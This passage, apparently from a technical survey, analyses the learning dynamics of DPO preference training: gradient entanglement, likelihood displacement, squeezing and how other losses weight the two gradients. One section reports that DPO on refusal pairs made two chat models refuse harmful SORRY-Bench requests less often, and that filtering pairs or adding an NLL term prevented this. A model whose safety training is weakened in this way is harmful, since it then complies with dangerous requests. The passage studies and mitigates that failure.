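The two responses share the same parameters, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely also affects the preferred one. If the parameter gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ point in similar directions and $g_l$ is much longer, the push against the rejected response lowers the preferred response's probability more than the push toward the preferred response raises it. Both responses then become less likely, but the margin still grows because the rejected response's log-probability falls further.

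Sasaki and Sato recorded a clear case of this when training GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308. The rejected responses' average fell from −259 to −437, so the gap widened from 12 to 129. Training went well by DPO's measure, but a typical preferred response became more than $10^{26}$ times less likely.

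### One step on one pair

A DPO step on a single pair moves the parameters by $\kappa(g_w - g_l)$, where $\kappa = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the pair weight. To first order, a log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the two changes as

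$$\Delta \log P_w \approx \kappa\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta \log P_l \approx \kappa\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

These are Jian and colleagues' formulas with the factors $P_w$ and $P_l$ divided out. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ appears in both lines, so each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $\kappa\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. A small enough step on one pair therefore never narrows that pair's margin, however the likelihood of each response changes.

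Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.5$. In units of $\kappa$, the step breaks down as follows:

| Part of the step | Change in log P_w | Change in log P_l |
|---|---|---|
| Along g_w | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Away from g_l | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| Whole step | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Both log-probabilities fall, and the gap between them grows by 2. If we swap the lengths of the two gradients and keep their inner product, both log-probabilities rise, the preferred response's by 2.5 and the rejected response's by 0.5, so the gap again grows by 2.

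Three outcomes are possible for a single pair:

| Inner product of g_w and g_l | log P_w | log P_l |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Above the squared length of g_w, below that of g_l | Falls | Falls further |
| Above the squared length of g_l, below that of g_w | Rises further | Rises |

The preferred response can't become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely, because the inner product of their gradients never exceeds the product of the gradients' lengths and so can't exceed both squared lengths. The factor $\kappa$ is positive and multiplies both changes, so neither $\beta$ nor the pair weight affects their signs.

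The preferred response becomes less likely when the cosine between the gradients exceeds the ratio of their lengths, $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. In the example, the cosine is 0.75 and the ratio is 0.5. If the two gradients have the same length, the ratio is 1 and the preferred response can't become less likely, however similar the directions. DPO therefore does have a gradient imbalance that matters, between the lengths of the parameter gradients, and the ratio $P_l/P_w$ doesn't measure it.

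### Why one gradient is longer

The gradient of a whole network is hard to write down, but its last layer is simple. That layer takes the hidden state $h$, a vector in which the network encodes the prompt and the tokens so far, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits. For a token $y$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to $W$ is

$$(e_y - p)\,h^\top$$

where $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 in the entry for $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The bracket is the softmax residual, the difference between the actual token and the model's prediction. Its entry for $y$ is 1 minus the token's probability, the same factor as in the derivatives with respect to token logits. If many other tokens share the remaining probability, a token with a probability of 0.2 therefore has a gradient about eight times as long as one with a probability of 0.9, for the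 same hidden state.

The last layer seems to be fairly representative of the rest of the network. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used only last-layer gradients to compute the conditions under which the preferred response becomes less likely on Mistral-7B. These conditions closely matched those computed from the full gradient.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses often comes before a fall in the likelihood of both responses, and residuals help to explain why. The fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the preferred responses' tokens, which shrinks their residuals and shortens $g_w$ before DPO begins. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw the preferred responses' implicit reward decline with this step and stay above zero without it. But falls can also happen without it, since Razin and colleagues found them in base models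 that hadn't been fine-tuned this way.

Off-policy solutions should have the opposite effect because their tokens are unlikely and so have large residuals. In Yan and colleagues' 33-billion-parameter run with dataset solutions, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Length also matters, because a response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Suppose every token contributes a gradient with a squared length of 1, and any two of these have an inner product of 0.1, whether they come from the same response or not. A preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 then give

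$$\|g_w\|^2 = 1090, \qquad \|g_l\|^2 = 4180, \qquad g_w \cdot g_l = 2000$$

In units of $\kappa$, the preferred response changes by −910 and the rejected one by −2,180, so both fall. If each response had 100 tokens, the changes would be +90 and −90. Under these assumptions, the preferred response falls whenever the rejected one is more than nine tokens longer.

The assumption of positive overlap is realistic for hidden states. Razin and colleagues found that more than 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of rated answers. The rejected response was often longer in the pairs they identified as most prone to displacement, whereas the preferred response was longer in the least prone pairs.

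Preferred responses are usually the longer ones in datasets such as AlpacaFarm, so their length should prevent a drop in likelihood more often than it contributes to one. Yet both responses often become less likely, so there must be other causes as well, such as small residuals in the preferred responses or effects from other pairs.

### Single tokens

In the last layer, the inner product of the two responses' gradients is a sum over every pairing of a position in one response with a position in the other. Each term is the inner product of the two positions' residuals times the inner product of their hidden states. A term is usually positive when the same token appears in similar contexts, and usually negative when two tokens compete in the same context.

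Yuan and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers the simplest case, in which each response is a single token and training changes only the last layer. If the model initially spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, including both responses, then

$$g_w \cdot g_l = -\frac{1}{M}\|h\|^2, \qquad \|g_w\|^2 = \|g_l\|^2 = \frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2$$

The inner product is negative, so the preferred token rises and the rejected one falls. The even spread turns out to be unnecessary. For any probabilities, the last-layer formula gives

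$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l = (1 - P_w + P_l)\,\|h\|^2$$

which can't be negative. Razin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole training run: on a single prompt with a fixed hidden state, the preferred token never becomes less likely. The toy softmax over complete responses has the same factor, $1 - P_w + P_l$, so it could never have produced a double fall.

In a real network, training changes the hidden state too. Write $W_z$ for the row of $W$ that produces token $z$'s logit. The gradient step moves the hidden state along $W_w - W_l$, which contributes the following to the change in $\log P_w$, in units of $\kappa$:

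$$\Big(W_w - \sum_z p_z W_z\Big) \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

This contribution is negative when moving the hidden state raises the logits of other likely tokens, on average, by more than it raises the preferred token's logit. This is more likely when $W_w$ and $W_l$ are closely aligned, because subtracting $W_l$ from $W_w$ then removes much of the preferred token's own direction.

Razin and colleagues tested the single-token case on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each model on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preference pairs were single tokens such as "Yes" over "No". The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in every run. For Llama-3-8B with "Yes" over "No", it fell from 0.99 to 0.03 on average across ten prompts. Displacement can therefore occur without long responses, shared wording or large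 datasets. The theorem for a fixed hidden state is correct, but it omits the part of the network that causes this drop.

### Responses that differ by one token

In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) had already linked the drop in the preferred response's probability to similarity between the preferred and rejected responses. The paper also introduced a modified loss called DPO-Positive. Yuan and colleagues report that Pal's group saw preferred responses lose probability when the edit distance was small, meaning that few changes would turn one response into the other.

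Yuan and colleagues' Theorem 3 adopts Pal and colleagues' assumptions and works out the change token by token. Consider two responses of equal length that differ only at position $m$, such as "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same phrase beginning with "Negative". The theorem treats the logits at each position as the trainable parameters and gives a different result for each part of the preferred response:

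- Before position $m$, the tokens and their contexts are identical, so their gradients cancel and nothing changes.
- At position $m$, the preferred token's log-probability rises by $1 - p_w + p_l$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the two competing tokens. The theorem in the main text has these two the wrong way round, but the derivation in the appendix has them right.
- After position $m$, the shared tokens fall, provided that the model predicts them more confidently after the preferred token than after the rejected one.

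For example, suppose that at a position after $m$ only two next tokens are possible, and the token shared by both responses has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.8 in the rejected one. The residuals are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.2), so the step moves the logits by their difference, (−0.1, +0.1). The shared token's log-probability falls by 0.02 in the preferred response and by 0.04 in the rejected one. The two gradients point in the same direction, and the rejected one is twice as long.

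Each such loss is small, but the losses add up over the rest of the response. If the competing tokens at position $m$ have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the preferred token gains 0.7 there. Thirty-five shared tokens that each lose 0.02 cancel that gain, and any further losses make the whole response less likely.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about confidence. If the model predicted the shared tokens more confidently after the rejected token, they would become more likely in both responses. The assumption is plausible after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, but it may not hold for a given pair. The calculation also applies one update to the logits of both contexts, as if the same parameters produced them. In real networks, an update for one context only partly carries over to the other. If the two contexts had separate parameters, the shared tokens of the preferred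 response would become more likely.

Shared wording before the difference can be more harmful than the theorem suggests, because earlier positions share parameters with position $m$. In a companion result for responses that differ only at the last token, Yuan and colleagues prove that the probability of the preferred last token rises, but not that the probability of the whole response does. If the gradients of a long shared opening oppose the step, the opening's probability can fall enough to outweigh the last token's gain.

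### Tests on trained models

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 small, with tweets as prompts and a correct or reversed sentiment label as the two responses. They fine-tuned the model first and varied the wording around the label:

| Responses | Log-probability of the preferred response | Cosine between g_w and g_l |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive." or "Negative." | Rises | Soon negative |
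| Label followed by "sentiment" | Falls | Positive |
| Label followed by "sentiment based on my judgement" | Falls further | Higher |

In a version with shared words before and after the label, the cosine between the gradients of individual tokens was negative for "positive" and "negative" and close to 1 for some of the identical tokens.

The ordering is as predicted, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred responses became less likely in both versions with extra words, even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for them to become more likely. They suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. The condition also covers only a plain gradient step on one pair, whereas these runs trained on many pairs with the same two responses.

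Yuan and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the TL;DR Reddit summarisation dataset without first doing supervised fine-tuning. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both tended to fall over training, and they moved up and down together from step to step. The researchers report that the rejected response's gradient often had the larger norm, which is necessary under the formula for both log-probabilities to fall.

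Training may only rarely raise the probability of the preferred response while lowering that of the rejected one. In *ChainPrune* (2026), a study of redundancy in long chains of reasoning, both changes occurred in only 3.4 per cent of training cases under DPO and about 14 per cent under SimPO, a variant that divides each log-probability by the response's length.

Razin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that overlap between responses drives the falls. Their similarity score adds up the hidden states at all positions of each response, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and then computes

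$$H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This is the formula for $\Delta \log P_w$ with its sign reversed and its gradients replaced by summed hidden states. It comes from setting all the residual products, which are mostly positive in practice, to 1.

They ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by this score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points of the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. For every model tested, the preferred responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Groups ranked by edit distance showed no such pattern, and the preferred responses became more likely in almost all of them. So Pal and colleagues were right that similarity matters, but counting changed tokens is a poor way to measure it outside controlled examples. The score may predict the fall partly because of length, since long rejected responses tend to raise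 it.

### Effects from other pairs

A training step normally averages over a batch of $N$ pairs. The change for pair $i$ is then

$$\Delta \log P_w^{(i)} \approx \frac{\eta\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_j)\; g_w^{(i)} \cdot \left(g_w^{(j)} - g_l^{(j)}\right)$$

Only the term with $j = i$ is the single-pair formula. The other terms can have either sign, so the guarantees for one pair no longer hold. An individual pair's margin can shrink, and its preferred response can even become less likely while its rejected response becomes more likely.

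In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared one gradient step on a single pair with one step on the entire dataset. The single-pair step made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the full-dataset step made many preferred responses less likely. Their theorem doesn't predict this decrease, because it has no terms for interactions between responses and implies that a response that wins all its comparisons always becomes more likely. They attribute the difference partly to similarities in meaning between responses.

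Razin and colleagues derive how training on one preference pair affects another when responses are single tokens. Suppose prompts A and B have similar hidden states. Training on B's pair lowers the probability of A's preferred token in two cases. In the first, the pairs contradict each other because A's preferred token is B's rejected token. In the second, both of B's tokens differ from A's preferred token, and on prompt A the model already considers B's preferred token more likely than B's rejected one. Raising the probability of B's preferred token on prompt B then also raises it on prompt A, which lowers the probability of A's preferred token.

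The GPT-2 sentiment data contain many contradictions, because the label preferred for a happy tweet is rejected for a sad one. That may be one reason the preferred responses became less likely, contrary to the prediction. It can't be the whole reason, since the single-token version has the same contradictions and its preferred responses became more likely.

Effects across prompts must also explain drops in probability on data the model never trained on. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred responses lost probability on a test set as well as on the training data. Test pairs contribute no gradient, so the probabilities of their responses can only change because of training on other pairs. Yuan and colleagues' TL;DR curves also come from an evaluation set, so they confirm that the two log-probabilities move together but don't test the condition for a single training pair.

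### How other losses weight the two gradients

Other preference losses also move the parameters along $g_w$ and away from $g_l$, but they may weight the two differently. The general step is $\eta(d_w g_w - d_l g_l)$, where $d_w$ and $d_l$ measure how strongly the loss responds to each log-probability. The changes become

$$\Delta \log P_w \approx \eta\left(d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\, g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

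$$\Delta \log P_l \approx \eta\left(d_w\, g_w \cdot g_l - d_l\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

When the cosine $\rho$ between the gradients is positive, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls if

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} < \frac{d_w}{d_l} < \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

In the example with squared lengths 1 and 4, the limits are 1.5 and 2.67. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the lower limit, so both responses become less likely. A ratio of 2 would raise the preferred response by 0.5 and lower the rejected one by 1, in units of $\eta d_l$. A ratio of 3 would make both more likely. The limits get closer together as the two directions become more similar, and when they nearly coincide, no ratio can do much to raise the preferred response while lowering the rejected one.

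The table lists the weights for six losses. $G_w$ and $G_l$ are the gains over the reference model, $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths in tokens, and $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are settings. For SimPO, $u = \beta(\log P_w/L_w - \log P_l/L_l)$.

| Loss | $d_w$ | $d_l$ | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | 1 |
| IPO | $2(\tau - G_w + G_l)$ | $2(\tau - G_w + G_l)$ | 1 |
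| SimPO | $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - u)/L_w$ | $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - u)/L_l$ | $L_l/L_w$ |
| CPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\log(P_w/P_l)) + \lambda$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\log(P_w/P_l))$ | Above 1 |
| KTO (simplified) | $\lambda_w\,\sigma'(G_w)$ | $\lambda_l\,\sigma'(G_l)$ | Depends on settings and gains |
| SPPO | $2(1/\beta - \log P_w)$ | $2(1/\beta + \log P_l)$ | Above 1 |

IPO's two weights are equal, so on a single pair it gives the same signs as DPO until the difference between the gains passes the target $\tau$. A common implementation divides each log-probability by the response's length, which gives IPO the same ratio of weights as SimPO.

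SimPO's ratio offsets the effect of length. In the example with 100 and 200 tokens, DPO lowers the log-probabilities of both responses, while SimPO's weights change them by equal and opposite amounts. But length is only one cause. In Yuan and colleagues' TL;DR runs with SimPO and IPO, the average log-probability per token still fell for both responses.

CPO omits the reference model and adds an NLL term with weight $\lambda$, which strengthens only the push along $g_w$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and two equally likely responses, the ratio is 21. Preferred responses consistently became more likely in Yuan and colleagues' CPO runs. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that CPO often exceeded the upper limit, so the rejected responses became more likely too.

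KTO judges each response separately as good or bad. The factor $\sigma'$, the slope of the sigmoid, is largest when a response has the same probability as under the reference model, and it shrinks as that probability rises or falls. The ratio between the preferred and rejected gradients therefore depends on the weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ and on how far each response's probability has moved from the reference model's. Yuan and colleagues draw no general conclusion about this ratio.

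SPPO uses squared errors to pull the two log-probabilities towards separate targets, high for the preferred response and low for the rejected one. The table follows Yuan and colleagues' version, which leaves out the reference model and assumes $1/\beta$ is very large. With $1/\beta = 1000$ and both log-probabilities at −100, the ratio is 1.22. In the TL;DR runs, SPPO raised the log-probabilities of the preferred responses and lowered those of the rejected ones.

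Computing each response's weight independently of the other doesn't guarantee that outcome. Chen, Wu and colleagues also tested DDRO, a loss that does this, and it too failed to separate the two responses on the small model Pythia-2.8B.

### Why Adam and gradient clipping do not rebalance a pair

Training software has two standard tools for gradients of uneven size, but neither corrects an overlong $g_l$, because both act after the software has added the two responses' contributions into one vector.

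Gradient clipping shortens that vector if its length exceeds a limit, but keeps its direction the same. In the example, $g_w - g_l$ has a length of about 1.41. Clipping it to 1 multiplies both changes by 0.71, so they become −0.35 and −1.77 instead of −0.5 and −2.5.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's update using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Ignoring the averaging over past steps, we can write the scale for parameter $k$ as $D_k$. The change in the preferred response is then

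$$\Delta \log P_w \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\sum_k D_k\, g_{w,k}\,(g_{w,k} - g_{l,k})$$

Adam scales both responses' contributions to parameter $k$ by the same factor $D_k$, so it changes the relative weight of the parameters but not of the two responses. This can still change the outcome for a particular pair. If $g_w = (0.5, 1)$ and $g_w - g_l = (-3, 1)$, a plain gradient step lowers $\log P_w$ by 0.5 units. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount and would raise it by 0.5. Other gradients give the reverse, so Adam does not systematically correct the imbalance in favor of the preferred response.

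Rebalancing a pair would require rescaling $g_w$ and $g_l$ separately before subtracting one from the other, as Yuan and colleagues propose. Chen, Wu and colleagues used AdamW, a common version of Adam, in all their runs. When they trained Pythia-2.8B with plain DPO, the preferred responses still often became less likely along with the rejected ones.

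## Where does the lost probability go?

When the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely, and these can include responses that appear in no training pair. Which responses gain probability depends on the network. Sometimes the probability goes to responses the model already favoured. It can also go to a response that means the opposite of the preferred one, and in one experiment this made models less safe after safety training.

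To first order, a DPO step on one pair changes the log-probability of any response $z$ by

$$\Delta \log P_z \approx \kappa\, g_z \cdot (g_w - g_l)$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of $\log P_z$ with respect to the parameters. Setting $z$ to either trained response gives the two formulas in which Yuan and colleagues found gradient entanglement. An unseen response changes only because its gradient overlaps with $g_w - g_l$.

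The two trained responses usually lose a negligible amount of probability, because whole responses have very little to begin with. But the same update can move large amounts of probability between unseen responses. This is easiest to see with single tokens, whose probabilities are much larger.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what a push against one option does to all the others. They considered a softmax layer on top of a fixed hidden state. Pushing down option $l$ changes the logits by

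$$\Delta z_l = -\eta'(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta'\, p_i \quad \text{for every other option } i$$

where $\eta'$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden state. The push raises every other logit in proportion to that option's probability, so the likeliest option gets the largest boost. With three options, a step of $\eta' = 1$ against C gives:

| Option | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
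|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.783 |
| B | 0.29 | +0.29 | 0.215 |
| C (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

A's probability rises by 0.083, of which only 0.008 comes from C. The other 0.075 comes from B, although the step did not target B. If the step had lowered C's logit and left the other logits unchanged, the probabilities of A and B would have grown by the same factor.

For a small step, an option other than $l$ gains only if its probability exceeds

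$$\sum_j p_j^2 - p_l$$

In the example this threshold is 0.56, which A exceeds and B doesn't. The threshold is high when the distribution is peaked, because the sum of squares is then large. It is also high when the rejected option is unlikely, because little is subtracted from that sum. If the same step targets A instead, the threshold is negative and both other options gain, making the probabilities 0.57, 0.42 and 0.011.

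Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected option always loses probability and that the most likely of the other options always gains. They call the concentration of probability on that option the squeezing effect. In a simulation with 50 options, they pushed down one with a probability of about $10^{-5}$. The most likely option gained probability, while three others that had been fairly likely dropped sharply. When they pushed down the most likely option instead, those three gained.

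They use this difference to explain why on-policy data often work better. A rejected response sampled from the model itself consists mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, whereas an off-policy one may contain many unlikely tokens. DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, even when the rejected response is already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, also attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives". It attributes the problem to poor control of the gradient on the rejected side rather than to preference training itself.

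### When the two residuals cancel

DPO also pushes the preferred response up, and in the same context this removes the squeeze. Suppose the preferred token $w$ and the rejected token $l$ follow exactly the same words. The model then has one probability vector $p$ for both, and the step moves the logits in the direction

$$(e_w - p) - (e_l - p) = e_w - e_l$$

The two softmax residuals share the term $-p$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Only the logits of the two tokens change, and the probabilities of all other options are scaled by a common factor. If B is preferred to C in the example, a unit step gives probabilities of 0.47 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.002 for C, so the favourite, A, now loses probability and B gains it.

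Two responses have the same context only up to the first token at which they differ. After that, the model has separate hidden states $h_w$ and $h_l$ and separate probability vectors $p$ and $q$. If training changes only the last layer, the logits after the rejected prefix move by

$$\kappa\left[(h_w \cdot h_l)(e_w - p) + \|h_l\|^2(q - e_l)\right]$$

The terms containing $p$ and $q$ cancel only if the two contexts have the same hidden state. To see how quickly the protection fades, suppose that both contexts have the probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, that B is the preferred token in one and C the rejected token in the other, and that the hidden states are equally long. A unit step then has the following effect after the rejected prefix:

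| Cosine between the hidden states | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.002 |

B starts at 0.29, so it loses probability once the cosine is below about 0.28.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. This holds for text that continues the rejected response. In this last-layer calculation, however, the push has no effect on the preferred response when the cosine is zero. Squeezing can therefore lower the preferred response's probability only if the contexts are similar enough for the push to affect it, yet different enough that the residuals don't cancel. Ren and Sutherland left this interaction to future work.

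### Squeezing in trained language models

In 2024, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses and answers to other questions. Almost all of these kinds of response became less likely during off-policy DPO.

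To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position in each preferred response and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens may not form a sentence, because the model predicts each one from the preceding words of the preferred response, not from the earlier top tokens. The increase therefore shows that the model's next-token distributions became more peaked, but not that any particular text became more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this peakedness is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

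The tracked responses also lost probability faster when supervised fine-tuning had lasted longer. The squeezing account predicts this, since fine-tuning makes the distributions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely. But fine-tuning also shortens $g_w$, which could produce the same pattern.

In a more direct test, Ren and Sutherland made the rejected responses more likely before DPO by running supervised fine-tuning on both responses of each pair instead of only the preferred one. During DPO, the total for the top tokens then rose more slowly, as did the loss of probability from other responses. Before DPO, these models were worse than those trained with the standard recipe, winning about 47 per cent of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, they won 69 per cent according to GPT-3.5 and 60 per cent according to Claude 3 Haiku. The change also doubled the supervised data, so weaker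 squeezing may not explain all of the improvement.

Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies the same analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers to each question. Sparing certain tokens in the wrong answers from the downward push improved average mathematics scores for several Qwen2.5 models. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the softmax residuals. Lowering a response's probability makes its residual grow, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. The paper proposes an optimiser that penalises sharp curvature.

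### Tokens with the opposite meaning

Squeezing can't explain the single-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, because there the preferred and rejected tokens had the same context and their residuals cancelled. What lowered the preferred token was the movement of the hidden state along $W_w - W_l$. Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to

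$$W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

plus an amount that is the same for all other tokens. Their proof treats hidden states as free parameters, which real networks compute from shared weights. The tokens that gain most are those whose rows of the output matrix point along the difference between the two trained tokens.

That difference needn't resemble the preferred token. "No" and "Never" both express denial, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the denial and leaves whatever else distinguishes them. In the following invented example, the first number in each output vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. A third number, equal for "No" and "Never", sets the starting probabilities. The hidden state has length 1, and the changes are in units of $\kappa$:

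| Token | Output vector | Starting probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−3, 0) | 0.05 | −2 | −0.65 |
| Never (rejected) | (−4, 2) | 0.05 | −9 | −7.65 |
| Nope | (−4, 0) | 0.50 | −4 | −2.65 |
| Yes | (3, 0) | 0.40 | +3 | +4.35 |

The hidden state moves along (1, −2), towards agreement and away from emphasis. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but "Yes" is the only token that becomes more likely.

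Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. They call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to much worse responses, and benign when it moves to equally good ones. The largest fall in their tests was that of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, which was benign by this standard because the tokens that gained were other forms of the same word, such as "yes".

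### Does the likeliest response always gain?

According to Theorem 2 of Jian and colleagues, if a DPO step lowers the probability of the preferred response, it also lowers that of the rejected one, and the lost probability goes mainly to the model's most probable response, $y^*$. If the step lowers the probability of the rejected response, the lost probability goes to the preferred response or to $y^*$, depending on their starting probabilities and on how similar the gradients are.

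The first part can't hold for every network. In the invented example, "Nope" is the model's most probable token, yet it loses even more probability than the preferred token does. By the general formula for $\Delta \log P_z$, the most probable response loses probability whenever its gradient is more similar to the rejected response's gradient than to the preferred response's. The rule also requires that $y^*$ be neither the preferred nor the rejected response. In several of Razin and colleagues' tests, the preferred token was itself the most probable, and it still lost probability.

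Jian and colleagues tested the theorem on a single question, "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and built pairs from five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. During DPO, the correct answers gained probability, the incorrect ones lost it, and the omitted answer also gained. This fits the second part of the theorem but doesn't test the first, because the preferred answers never lost probability. To remedy the imbalance, they train on the supervised and preference objectives jointly and add a penalty whenever $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$.

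The "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" can each occur without the other, although the 2026 paper on sharpness-aware minimisation treats them as the same thing. Only squeezing occurred in the arithmetic test, where the model's favourite gained probability but the preferred answers didn't lose any. The "No" over "Never" example showed only displacement, since the preferred token lost probability and the favourite didn't gain any.

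### Safety training that reduced refusals

For whole responses, the hidden states at every position matter. Razin and colleagues combined them into a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), which is high when the preferred response's hidden states overlap more with those of the rejected response than with one another. Comparing only the final hidden states of the two responses didn't predict displacement in their tests.

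They then looked for displacement with practical consequences. Using unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, they sampled two responses per prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and they marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. The two models already refused most requests, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals.

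DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but they dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The preferred refusals became less likely, and the models complied with some requests they had previously refused twice. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

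The responses were on-policy, so sampling from the model isn't enough to prevent harmful displacement. Similarity within pairs seems to matter more. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone also reduced refusals.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but keeping more made the rate drop again. Adding an NLL term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. In most of the high-scoring pairs, both responses had the same label, so discarding pairs by label alone might achieve much of the same effect.

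This is the clearest case of displacement causing harm, but the evidence dates from 2024 and comes from two fairly small models and a dataset full of near-duplicate refusals. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

### Does DPO overrate unseen responses?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO is prone to favouring unseen responses. In Theorem 4.1, they show that every policy PPO can reach by perfectly optimising a reward model fitted to the same data also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises this loss.

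Their example has three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one pair in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. The DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (P_2/P_1)^\beta\right)$$

which is lowest whenever $P_2 = 0$, whatever the third response gets. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 is therefore optimal for DPO, although it nearly always gives a response that nobody rated. PPO can't reach this policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor and so leaves the third response at 0. Kim and colleagues prove a more general version of the point about DPO: a policy that minimises the loss still does so if one scales down all its probabilities for seen responses by the same factor and spreads the remainder over unseen ones in any way.

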